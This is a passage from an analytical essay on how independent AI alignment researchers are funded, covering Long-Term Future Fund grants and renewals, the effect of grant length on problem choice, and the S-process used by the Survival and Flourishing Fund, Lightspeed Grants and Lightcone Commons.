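In September 2020 the fund gave Miles another $60,000, again without saying what period the grant covered. The average views on his videos had grown about fivefold. Habryka said it would not surprise him if more than 15 per cent of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel. He also thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that rapid growth was bad for the field, in which case successful videos would do harm.

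Nine videos from the two years after the first grant averaged 107,000 views, or about 963,000 in total. The two grants together come to about 10 cents per view. Views are an imperfect measure, because the fund wanted to attract capable researchers and nobody knows how many the videos attracted. But the managers could check view counts within 17 months, and most theoretical research produces nothing they could check that soon.

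### Vanessa Kosoy

Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of how intelligent machines learn and how people could make them safe. In November 2020 the fund gave her $100,000 for independent research, without stating how long the grant was meant to last. She had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research.

Habryka knew some of her other work but had not fully understood her main research programme. He relied on strong references from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, several independent researchers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the best in the field. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

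The fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists a second grant of $100,000, which covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years. MIRI paid the other half. She had continued to publish her research in blog posts. Habryka still relied mainly on other people to judge its quality, and had not found anyone who could explain it to him in a straightforward way.

Kosoy's second grant shows that the fund could renew slow theoretical work without a result its evaluator could assess. Her reputation protected her from having to produce such a result quickly. A newcomer with an equally difficult theory and no admirers at MIRI would have had much less protection. But if Kosoy's approach had been failing, Habryka would have needed her referees to notice and tell him.

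### The renewal policy

During the December 2020 session, someone worried that the fund rarely supported the same person twice, and that independent researchers would go back to safer work in universities and established organisations. Gleave replied that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the researcher was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option. He expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for retraining or a single project. Renewals also tended to face a higher bar than first grants, and managers examined past work in detail.

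A researcher could therefore make good progress and still not qualify if a suitable organisation would hire them. Gleave thought most people were more productive in organisations. He made an exception for Joe Collman, who received $10,000 in 2019 and $25,000 in 2020 for work on having AI systems debate each other so that people can check their claims. Collman had made progress alone and begun working with a researcher at OpenAI. Gleave hoped the second grant would give Collman results to show employers or other funders. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in universities and were more willing to support independent work for longer.

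The higher bar follows from hits-based giving. Suppose a fund supports 100 newcomers, of whom 10 would eventually do something valuable. After a year, 7 of these 10 have promising results, and so do 18 of the other 90. Someone with promising results has a 28 per cent chance of success (7 of 25), and someone without them has a 4 per cent chance (3 of 75). A new applicant has a 10 per cent chance. If money is limited, the fund should renew the 25 people with promising results and give the rest of its money to new applicants. The fund was right to support all 100 at the start, because it could not yet tell who was more likely to succeed.

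### Slow work with nothing to show

The policy works less well for slow research. Suppose that only 3 of the 10 eventual successes have promising results after a year, along with the same 18 others. The people without promising results then have a 9 per cent chance of success (7 of 79), almost as good as a new applicant's. If the fund replaces them, it gains very little and drops 7 of the 10 projects that would have succeeded. A year without results counts against a project only if a successful one would probably have produced some by then.

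Gleave said the fund would not renew a grant that was "clearly not working". His answer did not settle what should happen to a researcher who has an unsolved problem and no results, and who may not be clearly failing but has not shown strong progress either. A fair evaluator could look for intermediate progress, such as a proof that a tempting approach cannot work. But researchers who are getting nowhere can also say their work is slow, and an evaluator may struggle to distinguish them from researchers who are making slow progress.

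It would help to agree at the start on what a good first year would look like. The managers sometimes noted what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, but they had no formal process for this. Habryka said that making a useful set of forecasts for his own organisation took at least 5 to 10 hours, which is more than the fund could spend on an average application. A few sentences about expected progress would take much less time and protect slow projects better than a general promise to tolerate failure.

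The fund did renew grants for some slow work. Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who studied how AI might develop, received $30,000 in April 2019 and a third grant, of $80,401, in 2021. Her main output from the first two grants was a report comparing the brains of primates and birds and a draft comparing biological evolution with machine learning. Daniel Eth thought the questions were ambitious and neglected, although both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions. He advised her to share more unfinished work to get feedback and more readers, which would also have given the next evaluator more to judge.

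The length of the fund's commitments varied. It offered Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a three-year PhD in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge. It also shared with Open Philanthropy a $106,000 grant for Josh Jacobson to research practical ways to protect people's safety and productivity. That grant came in two halves because of its size and the uncertainty about the project, and Jacobson would receive the second half only after a satisfactory progress report at six months.

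These cases do not show whether short grants pushed researchers towards safer problems. Turner, Kosoy and McCaslin all kept their funding while doing speculative work, but the fund did not publish comparable accounts of renewals it refused. There is also no record of the projects that researchers avoided because they expected to need results within a year.

### Sempere's review of early grants

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the outcomes of the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere left out five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest and rated the other 23, worth $803,650 in total. All the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

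Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists) and contacted a few of the grantees. He rated each grant on whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
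| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or exceeded expectations, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40 per cent. If every grant with very little information had succeeded, the rate would be 74 per cent.

Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did much better than others. This supports the fund's use of past work as evidence, but that practice may also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had results that were unpublished or hard to find. An evaluator who judged renewals from a quick online search would miss those results.

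Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. A reader thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. The ratings are not enough to show who was right, because hits-based giving depends on how valuable the best grants were, and a modest workshop that went as planned and a major discovery could both count as successes. The sample also included organisations and community projects, so it is weaker evidence about individual researchers than its size suggests.

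Sempere made all the ratings alone, mostly from public information, and kept nearly all the individual assessments private to avoid harming grantees. Sempere was also not fully independent of the fund. In November 2020, the fund had awarded Sempere $41,337 for a year of research, and Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the review, was a guest manager of the fund in 2021.

In 2023 the managers said they were doing further evaluations, including of grants that paid people to learn new skills, and hoped to involve outside groups. They expected to publish the results eventually, but there seems to be no later public review of the fund's grantees as a group.

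The fund also seems not to have published a renewal rate. Its reports from September 2020 and spring 2021 list 39 grants, at least seven of which went to individuals it had supported before. Calculating a renewal rate would also require knowing how many people applied again and were turned down. It would help to know how many never reapplied, and whether they had found jobs or had expected a refusal.

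## Independent alignment researchers on six- and twelve-month grants

A funder deciding on a renewal can judge only the work done in the evidence window, which is the length of the grant minus the decision time and a safety margin in case the decision is late. If the funder takes two months to decide and the researcher allows a one-month margin, a six-month grant leaves three months of work to show. A twelve-month grant leaves nine, three times as many, because the same three months are subtracted from both.

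Slow decisions therefore hurt short grants most. If the decision takes four months instead of two, the window shrinks from 9 months to 7 on a twelve-month grant and from 3 months to 1 on a six-month grant. The Long-Term Future Fund typically answered in about a month, but some applicants waited far longer, so a careful applicant has to plan for a long wait.

### Why short grants favour quick problems

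Some problems take much longer than others to produce a first result. As an illustration, suppose results arrive at a constant monthly rate, so a researcher who has nothing yet is as likely to succeed next month as at the start. If the average wait is *m* months, the chance of having a result after *t* months is 1 − e^(−t/m). Suppose also that each renewal requires a new result. To stay funded for two years, the researcher needs three renewals on six-month grants but only one on twelve-month grants.

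| | Problem averaging 2 months | Problem averaging 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Has a result to show on a six-month grant | 78% | 31% |
| Has a result to show on a twelve-month grant | 99% | 68% |
| Stays funded for two years on six-month grants | 70% | 9% |
| Stays funded for two years on twelve-month grants | 99% | 68% |

Choosing the quick problem makes a researcher 2.5 times as likely to have a result in time on a six-month grant and about 1.5 times as likely on a twelve-month grant.

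Short grants can favour work on a quick problem even when the funder would value a result on a slow one more. Suppose the funder values a result on the slow problem at 2 points and a result on the quick problem at 1. On a six-month grant, a researcher can expect 0.63 points from the slow problem and 0.78 from the quick one, so the quick problem is the better choice for renewal. On a twelve-month grant, the slow problem is better, with 1.35 expected points against 0.99.

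The example depends on the funder wanting at least one result. If the funder counted results instead, the quick problem would produce four times as many regardless of grant length, so longer grants would not reduce the slow problem's disadvantage. Giving credit for partial progress would reduce it. But assuming a constant rate of results may understate the disadvantage, since many slow problems require months of reading before any result is possible.

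Researchers do plan around the window. In *Should we fund people for more years at a time?* (2023), a discussion Ryan Carey started on the EA Forum, one commenter pointed out that slow decisions and badly timed deadlines force people on one-year grants to have something to show after about six months. In the example, the slow problem has a 53 per cent chance of a result within six months, and the quick one has a 95 per cent chance.

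### Living on successive grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supported John Wentworth's work on shared concepts. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth wrote that each application took about a day and that the answer usually came in about a month. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose his own research questions.

The application took only a day because Wentworth had already done most of the work. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant in late 2019. He cited Oliver Habryka's rough rule that successful applicants usually had at least one of three things: an application that clearly showed they understood the problem and had a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth thought most newcomers would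 need the public writing. Ruth had only one blog post, so she would need to write more before applying.

*Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* reports that its writer needed money for rent and food, and that both funders and employers wanted "legible" evidence of ability before they would provide it.

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund, and both turned him down. He had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. He also had to take time off for accounts and taxes.

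Möhn did not blame the funders. He thought his results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. He left research and later worked with Ashgro, an organisation that supports the field by sponsoring other people's projects.

Another researcher, writing on the EA Forum, kept their job until their first one-year grant was final. Each renewal then arrived well before the previous grant ran out, though the researcher noted that this was a sample of one. They also argued that winning a grant one year is strong evidence that an applicant can win one the next, since the applicant will have more experience and better connections.

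Linchuan Zhang replied that this overstated the security of a first grant. A funder might pay someone to test whether they suit the work even if it thinks they have only a 20 per cent chance of being outstanding. If it later renewed grants only for the outstanding people, four out of five would lose their funding. Zhang advised people not to consider a three-month or one-year grant as secure as an ordinary job unless the funder had explicitly said it was.

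Some short grants are not meant to be renewed. Open Philanthropy's career transition grants were one-off by default, and most lasted less than a year. A grantee who takes a job afterwards may have done what the funder wanted.

A researcher can also lose funding because the funder is short of money. In 2021 Wentworth described the Long-Term Future Fund as having too few good projects to spend its money on. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), he reported that the situation had since reversed over a month or two. He relied mostly on word of mouth, and had heard that the fund paying his own grant was among those short of money.

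One commenter in Carey's discussion misjudged this change, applied late, was refused, and temporarily could not continue safety research. The commenter could cope with a very variable income given about six months' warning, and wanted a realistic estimate of the chance of another grant more than a guarantee. Another former grantee moved away from grant funding largely because it lacked job security, and often heard the same complaint from others.

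### Theoretical agendas in 2025 and 2026

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a way to build a detailed model of the world that people could read and use to solve safety problems, without building an AI system that has its own goals. Ruthenis thought the work could take three to five years, or somewhat less than a decade on a more cautious estimate. With twelve-month grants, even the shorter estimate would require two to four renewals.

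At the end of 2023, Ruthenis expected solid intermediate results in about two years, by the end of 2025. If a first result takes two years on average, the illustrative example gives a 31 per cent chance of having one in time to renew a twelve-month grant, the same as for the eight-month problem on a six-month grant. An evaluator would have to judge progress on parts of the plan instead. Ruthenis made this easier by dividing the work into three subproblems and stating how far each had got. The theory for one was well developed, another had no formal statement yet, and work on the third had barely begun.

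Ruthenis needed only $40,000 a year because of low living costs, but expected no funder except the Long-Term Future Fund to provide it. Ruthenis wrote that if the fund met with disaster or changed its priorities, "I would be completely at sea." The fund closed 11 months later. Ruthenis's profile page still carried a request for additional funders in March 2026.

A donor who supported Ruthenis's project on Manifund was impressed by the approach but somewhat sceptical of theory compared with experiments, and admitted a limited ability to judge theoretical work. Habryka also found it hard to judge Vanessa Kosoy's research, but he could consult several established people who admired it.

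Abram Demski, who works on AI safety and decision theory, had more time before he needed new money. In 2025 he raised funding for both that year and 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026). He began raising money for 2027 in January 2026, and he had further savings or income to fall back on.

In his update to donors, Demski reported that he had mentored four people during the year and published a paper with two of them. He also published a second paper, which he considered an incremental improvement on the first, and wrote a blog post every day in November. He wrote the update mainly because Manifund had reminded him to. His year suggests that a theorist can give evaluators regular evidence of work without solving the main problem, although an evaluator could not tell from the number of papers and posts how much closer Demski was to solving it.

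Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if developers build it on the same principles as the human brain, has had longer support. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, a research funder, have supported his work since August 2022. Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) describes a result on human social instincts, published at the end of 2024, as "years in the making". He then felt that further neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and turned to what he considered the more important problem of applying this knowledge to making AI safe.

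The new problem was much harder. Byrnes compared his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud, and he ended the year with two rough plans that he thought had severe flaws. He kept a list of what he had learned during the year to keep his spirits up. A list like that could also help an evaluator tell slow progress from no progress.

Kosoy has moved from individual grants to funding through an organisation. ALTER (2026), the nonprofit that pays her salary, reported in mid-2026 that UK government bodies and Open Philanthropy had funded her and her research team until about the end of 2027. She had roughly 18 months of funding left, about three times the length of a six-month grant.

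### Did short grants change what people worked on?

These accounts show that uncertain funding interrupts research, causes stress and leads some people to leave. They are less clear about how much time people lose to applications. Wentworth's applications took a day each, and much of the writing he did to convince funders was also useful to other researchers. He considered this writing a central part of working in a field that had not yet agreed on its basic concepts.

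These cases are much weaker evidence that short grants change researchers' choice of problem. None of these researchers described abandoning a slow problem for a quick one to win a renewal. Ruthenis and Demski kept working on theory while raising money a year or two at a time. Byrnes moved to a harder problem while he had steady support, as one would expect if long funding encourages ambition. But he had been interested in the problem since 2019 and might have made the same choice on annual grants.

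A funder's preferences can also be mistaken for an effect of grant length. Ruthenis thought funders had become too focused on large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. A theorist who switches to experiments on these models may do so because experiments produce results sooner or because funders prefer the subject. A three-year grant would ease the pressure for quick results but would not change funders' preference for the subject.

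One commenter in Carey's discussion thought funders lose a great deal by insisting on work they can check. If a funder wants projects in the top 10 per cent for both impact and how easily it can understand them, and the two qualities are unrelated, only 1 per cent of projects qualify. The commenter suspected that the two might even conflict, because companies are more likely to have already taken up valuable ideas that are easy to explain. The commenter proposed giving several years of basic income to people who had shown they were motivated to do good. This would remove the pressure to produce checkable work, but the funder would have to judge people's motives and ability, which are also hard to check.

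People who left the field seldom write about it, though Möhn did. Someone who chose a quick problem from the start has even less to report, and may not know that the grant's length influenced the choice. The available accounts therefore come mostly from people who stayed, often with good reputations and strong views about what to study. These accounts probably understate the pressure on newcomers like Ruth.

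### The argument over longer grants

Carey proposed grants of two to five years for people with substantial track records. Longer grants would save time for applicants and evaluators, but he thought the main benefit would be career security, which matters more as people get older or have children. He argued that grantmakers could easily overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs. He accepted one-year grants for people early in their careers, who are more likely to need to change projects.

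One commenter objected that if a funder gives a senior person $300,000 for three years, it can't give that money to a better newcomer in the second or third year. The size of this loss depends on how often the funder would have refused a renewal. If it would refuse 10 per cent of people each year, it can expect to spend about $29,000 on someone it would otherwise have dropped. If it would refuse half of them each year, the figure is $125,000. This supports Carey's distinction, since some established people had applied for years without a refusal. He also expected such people to return money they didn't need.

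The same commenter argued that tenured professors and government employees have great job security but low productivity. Another replied that research shows job insecurity harms productivity and health, and that short grants exclude good candidates with children or large mortgages. Neither commenter compared grantees on long and short grants.

Many funders do not have enough money to promise grants several years ahead. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund expected both to spend most of what they raised within a year, and criticised them for holding on to it. The Centre for Effective Altruism briefly offered two-year renewals to people building local groups, then dropped the option because its own funding was uncertain.

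Several suggestions would give researchers more security without a fixed three-year commitment. Under one, the grantee would send regular updates and the funder would keep paying monthly unless it gave reasonable notice that it was stopping. Supporters compared this to ordinary American employment, where people can lose their jobs at short notice but do not have to reapply every year. Researchers would also no longer need a result by a set date.

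Regular contact would take evaluators' time, though. Spending ten minutes a month on each of the 263 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in the year to March 2023 would take 526 hours a year. The fund's managers together had only about 3,000 hours for all their work.

Another suggestion was to follow each grant automatically with a smaller one, worth perhaps a fifth as much. Ruth would receive $12,000 after her $60,000 ran out, enough for another ten weeks. This would cover most of the three months she had allowed for the decision and a safety margin, so she could apply near the end of her first year, with more than 11 months of work to show. If the funder deducted the $12,000 from any new grant, the smaller grant would cost it extra money only when it refused a renewal.

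Fast progress in AI could be a reason to avoid slow research. Ruthenis anticipated the objection that a decade was too long to wait, and replied that this was a pessimistic estimate that assumed language models would not advance very quickly. If AI did advance quickly, Ruthenis argued, systems that excelled at mathematics could do years of the remaining work in almost no time, once someone had stated the problems formally.

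*Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a regrantor who gave the research programme $25,000, considers the same question from a funder's side. The regrantor thought that some of the basic research the programme supported had a low chance of success but might be critical if human-level AI took longer to arrive than expected. If it arrives sooner, work on problems that take a long time to solve is worth less, and grants that discourage such work do less harm.

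### Working alone or joining an organisation

Some funders doubt that people should work independently for long, even with secure funding. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 session, Adam Gleave argued that organisations offer huge advantages through their structure and mentorship. He also thought working alone was much worse for anyone who later wanted a traditional career. He was happy to support people who did not yet meet organisations' hiring standards but probably would within a few years. If organisations were growing too slowly to hire them, he preferred to help the organisations grow.

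Gleave thought independent grants could correct a weakness in hiring. Employers avoid candidates who might turn out either excellent or poor, because dismissing people harms morale and trial periods take a lot of supervision. A year of independent work lets such a candidate build a portfolio, and the funder takes the risk instead of the employer. He considered a short grant successful if it led to a job.

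Another participant replied that there were too few jobs for this to work for everyone. They said even entry-level posts in AI safety were very competitive, so a rejection was not strong evidence that the applicant would have done the job badly. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the competition, and had seen extremely talented people fail to get PhD places he was sure they would have won a few years earlier.

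The participant also pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had worked without mentors in the field. Their example shows that good research is possible without such mentors, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens, since nobody counts the people who tried and failed. Gleave said he would become more enthusiastic if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. Online forums helped, but he did not think they were enough.

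The participant and Wentworth also disagreed about academic incentives. The participant wanted most safety researchers to work in universities or other respected organisations, partly for the field's reputation, but thought a minority should remain free of the pressures there. Wentworth was more critical, writing that his undergraduate education had explicitly taught students to invent impressive accounts of how their research would help the world. He also argued that a field without agreed methods needs people who are not committed to senior researchers' plans. His argument is strongest for people with unusual ideas and enough technical background to pursue them. A beginner who needs to learn standard methods would probably benefit more from a supervisor.

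By 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund was also making a political argument for independent work. *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024), an appeal by one of its managers, noted that AI companies paid for a large share of technical safety research. People who hoped to work for a company might hesitate to criticise it, so the fund wanted some researchers outside the companies who could speak freely. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million would pay for ten years of work. The manager expected to spend part of such a sum on people in training, leaving enough for only two to five full-time independent researchers.

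The appeal also admitted that being a grantee was often a poor experience, and that mentorship and the structure of an organisation probably helped trainees a great deal. More than two thirds of a typical cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, applied to the fund afterwards. Many submitted competitive applications, and a grant let them do useful research while they looked for jobs.

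Whether researchers speak more freely without an employer depends on where they hope to work next. A researcher on a six-month grant who expects to need a job at an AI company has much the same reason not to criticise it as someone already applying there. Longer grants would weaken that reason, but researchers would still depend on their funder's approval.

Some independent researchers already use an institution only for administration. At the December 2020 session, a board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, said that such institutes can receive academic grants on a researcher's behalf, usually taking a smaller share than a university would. They can also formally employ researchers, which may give them access to health insurance or welfare benefits. Researchers can still choose their own problems. But academic grants remain difficult to win without a PhD or publications, and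 the institute does not provide the mentorship that Gleave considered most valuable.

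## The S-process, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Lightcone Commons

The S-process (short for "simulation process") lets each evaluator direct a share of a funder's money, so one strong supporter can get a researcher's unusual idea funded even if several other evaluators see little in it. When a funder averages evaluators' scores, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, such an idea is usually rejected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and its partners developed the S-process for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, later used it in two programmes that also take applications from individuals.

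### From valuations to grants

Evaluators first estimate how much good each additional dollar to each project would do. Suppose one evaluator values Ruth's first $30,000, enough for six months, at 8 points per dollar and her next $30,000 at 4, and values an institute's first $100,000 at 6 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 3. The software allocates each dollar of the evaluator's budget to the project where the evaluator values it most. With a budget of $100,000, Ruth gets $30,000 and the institute gets $70,000. With $150,000, Ruth gets $50,000 and the institute gets $100,000.

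Funders value evaluators in the same way. A funder might allocate the first $1 million by one evaluator's list, then split further money between that list and a second evaluator's once the first list reaches weaker projects. The evaluators see each other's numbers, discuss their disagreements and revise their own numbers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that in one earlier round, the evaluators voted on which topics to discuss, and the funders could adjust the final amounts.

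The choice of evaluators makes a large difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which six evaluators worked on the main track, three on a track for projects about freedom and three on a track for projects about fairness. SFF had expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per evaluator, while the fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million, or $0.6 million per evaluator. An applicant therefore needs support from an evaluator whom the funder trusts with a lot of money.

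### One enthusiastic evaluator

Suppose three evaluators give Ruth 5, 1 and −1 on the scale the Long-Term Future Fund used. Her average is 1.7, below the 2.5 she needs. In the S-process, the first evaluator can put her near the top of their list and fund her from their own share. The other two can decline to contribute but can't cancel the grant.

SFF's 2025 results suggest that this matters in practice. The fund created a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's valuations, and gave it money to allocate. The simulated evaluator allocated nothing to 57 of the 88 projects the round recommended. Thirty projects got their whole recommendation from a single track. The Open Memetics Institute, for example, received $100,000 from the freedom evaluators and nothing from anyone else.

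These figures probably overstate the disagreement. The simulated evaluator had only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and would have funded more projects with a larger budget. The published amounts also combine the evaluators in each track, so they don't show how many projects had only one supporter.

The round recommended money for three researchers by name: $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. These recommendations made up 2 per cent of the total. All three researchers had support from the main and freedom tracks and from the simulated average. The average supplied 19 per cent of their money, compared with 10 per cent for the whole round. The three had broader support than most projects on the list. The 2025 results therefore show the S-process helping organisations that an average might have rejected, but they don't show it doing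 the same for individuals.

Letting one enthusiastic evaluator decide also means that one person's mistake can fund a bad project. If each of twelve evaluators independently has a 5 per cent chance of greatly overrating a worthless project, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes. A worthless project wastes only the grant, which a funder who accepts many failures can tolerate. Harmful research is a more serious problem, because no evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make.

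### Splitting the cost

Several funders may want to support the same researcher. Suppose funder A brings $6 million to a round and wants the researcher to receive up to $100,000 in total. Funder B brings $2 million and wants the researcher to receive up to $150,000. They split the cost in proportion to their budgets while both want to contribute, so A pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the last $50,000 alone. The researcher receives $150,000, and each funder has paid $75,000.

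Both funders spend less than they were willing to, and the software moves the savings to the next projects on their lists. Evaluators should therefore list enough projects to use much more money than they expect to direct.

The rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other. Without it, each has a reason to hold back until the others have paid. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, calls this "donor-chicken" and blames it for some of the delay applicants experience.

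A funder can still avoid paying by hiding its interest. If A leaves the researcher off its list, B pays the full $150,000 and A saves $75,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for SFF four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants can game the system to some extent, but argues that they can't do it without making it obvious. He credits SFF with shutting out people who try. Shutting them out is easier with one funder and a dozen evaluators than on a platform open to many donors who may not know each other.

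### Speculation grants

An SFF round takes six to eight months, which is too long for someone living on savings. SFF therefore gives selected people, called speculators, budgets to make speculation grants at any time. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

Suppose a speculator gives Ruth $10,000 now, enough for two months. If the round later awards her $60,000, $10,000 of that goes back into the speculator's budget and Ruth receives the other $50,000. The speculation grant doesn't change her total, but she gets part of it months earlier.

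If the round awards Ruth nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the speculator's budget stays $10,000 smaller, leaving less for other applicants. The funder who supplied that budget bears the loss, and the speculator loses no personal money.

This arrangement encourages speculators to predict what the evaluators will like. Speculators can reuse the money that rounds repay, so a budget of $100,000 can eventually fund $1 million in grants if rounds repay 90 per cent of them, but only $200,000 if rounds repay half. A speculator who wants to support many people therefore has a strong reason to avoid applicants whose appeal to the evaluators is uncertain.

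In 2025 the evaluators mostly agreed with the speculators. Speculation grants to the recommended projects came to about $7.7 million. Only $0.59 million of that was above what the round recommended, and it all went to seven recipients. The largest gap was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had a speculation grant of $235,000 and a final recommendation of $85,000. The $0.59 million seems to exclude projects for which the round recommended nothing, so the speculators' record may be worse than it looks.

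Speculation grants supplied $540,000 (77 per cent) of the $698,000 due to the three named researchers, compared with 22 per cent for the whole round. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but for them the round mainly confirmed and topped up grants that speculators had already decided to make.

Speculation grants also became a way to screen applicants. SFF guarantees consideration in a round only to applicants who already have one. Evaluators can add others, but more than 95 per cent of the applications they assessed in past rounds had a speculation grant. Ruth would therefore have to convince a speculator before the enthusiastic evaluator was likely to see her application.

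She would also need a charity to receive the money on her behalf, because SFF requires nonprofit applicants to have charitable status or a sponsor that has it. Lightcone Infrastructure was to receive Wentworth's and Lorell's grants, and the Good Forever Foundation was to receive Payor's.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023 to make the S-process faster and easier for applicants. Individuals could apply for $5,000 to $5 million without a charitable sponsor, and the form was meant to take one or two hours. About five evaluators would assess the applications, and applicants would hear within 60 days of applying, or about a month after the deadline. Applicants with an urgent need could ask SFF's speculators, who used their existing budgets, for an answer within 14 days. Habryka wanted most applicants to hear within two weeks eventually, but set a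 less ambitious target for the first round.

Lightspeed described its cost-sharing as a series of refunds. The software first spent each evaluator's budget as if nobody else were taking part. If four evaluators each gave the same organisation $1,000, the software returned $750 to each, leaving the organisation with $1,000 in total. The software then spent the refunds on the evaluators' next choices, and repeated the process until almost nothing was left to refund.

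The Lightspeed programme planned to give $5 million but, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended $9.62 million. At Tallinn's request, the Fund included that sum in its own total of $21.29 million for a round, so adding the two programmes' totals would count the Lightspeed grants twice.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka opened Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 for donors who want to give away large sums without building a foundation. Mowshowitz expected many such donors to come from Anthropic and OpenAI, as staff there became able to sell their shares. A donor who already trusts an evaluator can take part with two or three hours of work. Habryka recommends about 10 hours for donors who need to find an evaluator to follow, and 50 for those who want to choose projects themselves.

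| | SFF main round, 2026 | Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size | $14M–28M | $5M | $15M–25M in the first round |
| Planned time from deadline to decision | about 5 months | about 1 month | 2 months |
| Faster option | speculation grant, usually paid within a month of approval | answer within 14 days | direct grant, with a future aim of 1–2 weeks |
| Individuals | need a charity to receive the money | could apply without a sponsor | can apply without a sponsor |

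Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with funding and who is involved, then give logistical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says the platform checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provides a sponsor to handle the grant. Some donors can also fund work that doesn't qualify. The platform imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some people entered the first round without filling in another form.

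Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money Coefficient Giving has long distributed, were expected to be among the largest donors to the first round. The ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund planned to contribute about $2 million each. The Long-Term Future Fund was closing, and this was most of its remaining money.

Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, and recommendations were due around 22 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants, and its website linked to a report on what the round had funded. The round was probably larger than planned, because on 1 November Manifund listed $45 million as the platform's expected giving for 2026, and the second round was not due to finish until January 2027.

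Rounds take place every three months, so an applicant waits an average of six weeks for the next deadline. The decision takes another two months, for a total of about three and a half months, roughly twice the Long-Term Future Fund's mean. Payment can take another month.

If Ruth had a 12-month grant and wanted to renew it through Lightcone Commons, she would need to apply by a deadline at least three months before her money ran out. The last such deadline would fall three to six months before the end of the grant, so she would have six to nine months of work to show as evidence. But applicants can edit their applications after submitting them, so she could add results while the evaluators were still reading.

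SFF's timetable makes renewals harder. Its 2026 main round had an April deadline and was due to pay out by the end of the year. If the 2027 round followed the same calendar, someone paid in December would have to reapply in April, after only four months of work, or risk a funding gap of several months.

### Evaluators' time and AI tools

Each SFF evaluator is supposed to spend 30 hours on a round. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications left after the speculators' screening. An evaluator who divided the 30 hours equally would have had nine minutes for each. Together, the twelve evaluators on the main round's three tracks would have had about 1.8 hours per application, roughly half of what the Long-Term Future Fund had for much smaller grants.

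Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours on each round, sometimes several times that, and still felt short of time despite knowing many of the applicants from earlier years. He spent much of that time going through all the applications more than once, as the rules required. He wrote that nobody could keep so many in their head and that the process was "clearly breaking down", though he still viewed it positively overall.

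SFF used AI in five to ten ways in 2026. One tool compared evaluators' notes with a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful, and suggested improvements. At least one evaluator seems to have thought they had to judge applications by this checklist, although SFF meant it as a suggestion. Mowshowitz thought that better tools had helped a lot, that improvements made during the round were already bringing large gains, and that many easy improvements remained.

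Habryka disliked the checklist and planned to rebuild the tools. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators a generous budget for language models and lets them decide how to use it. This should suit people who judge research in different ways, but it will make it harder to learn which uses of AI improve decisions. Mowshowitz's account is good evidence that the tools saved effort, but testing whether they led to better grants would require comparing evaluators' choices with and without them.

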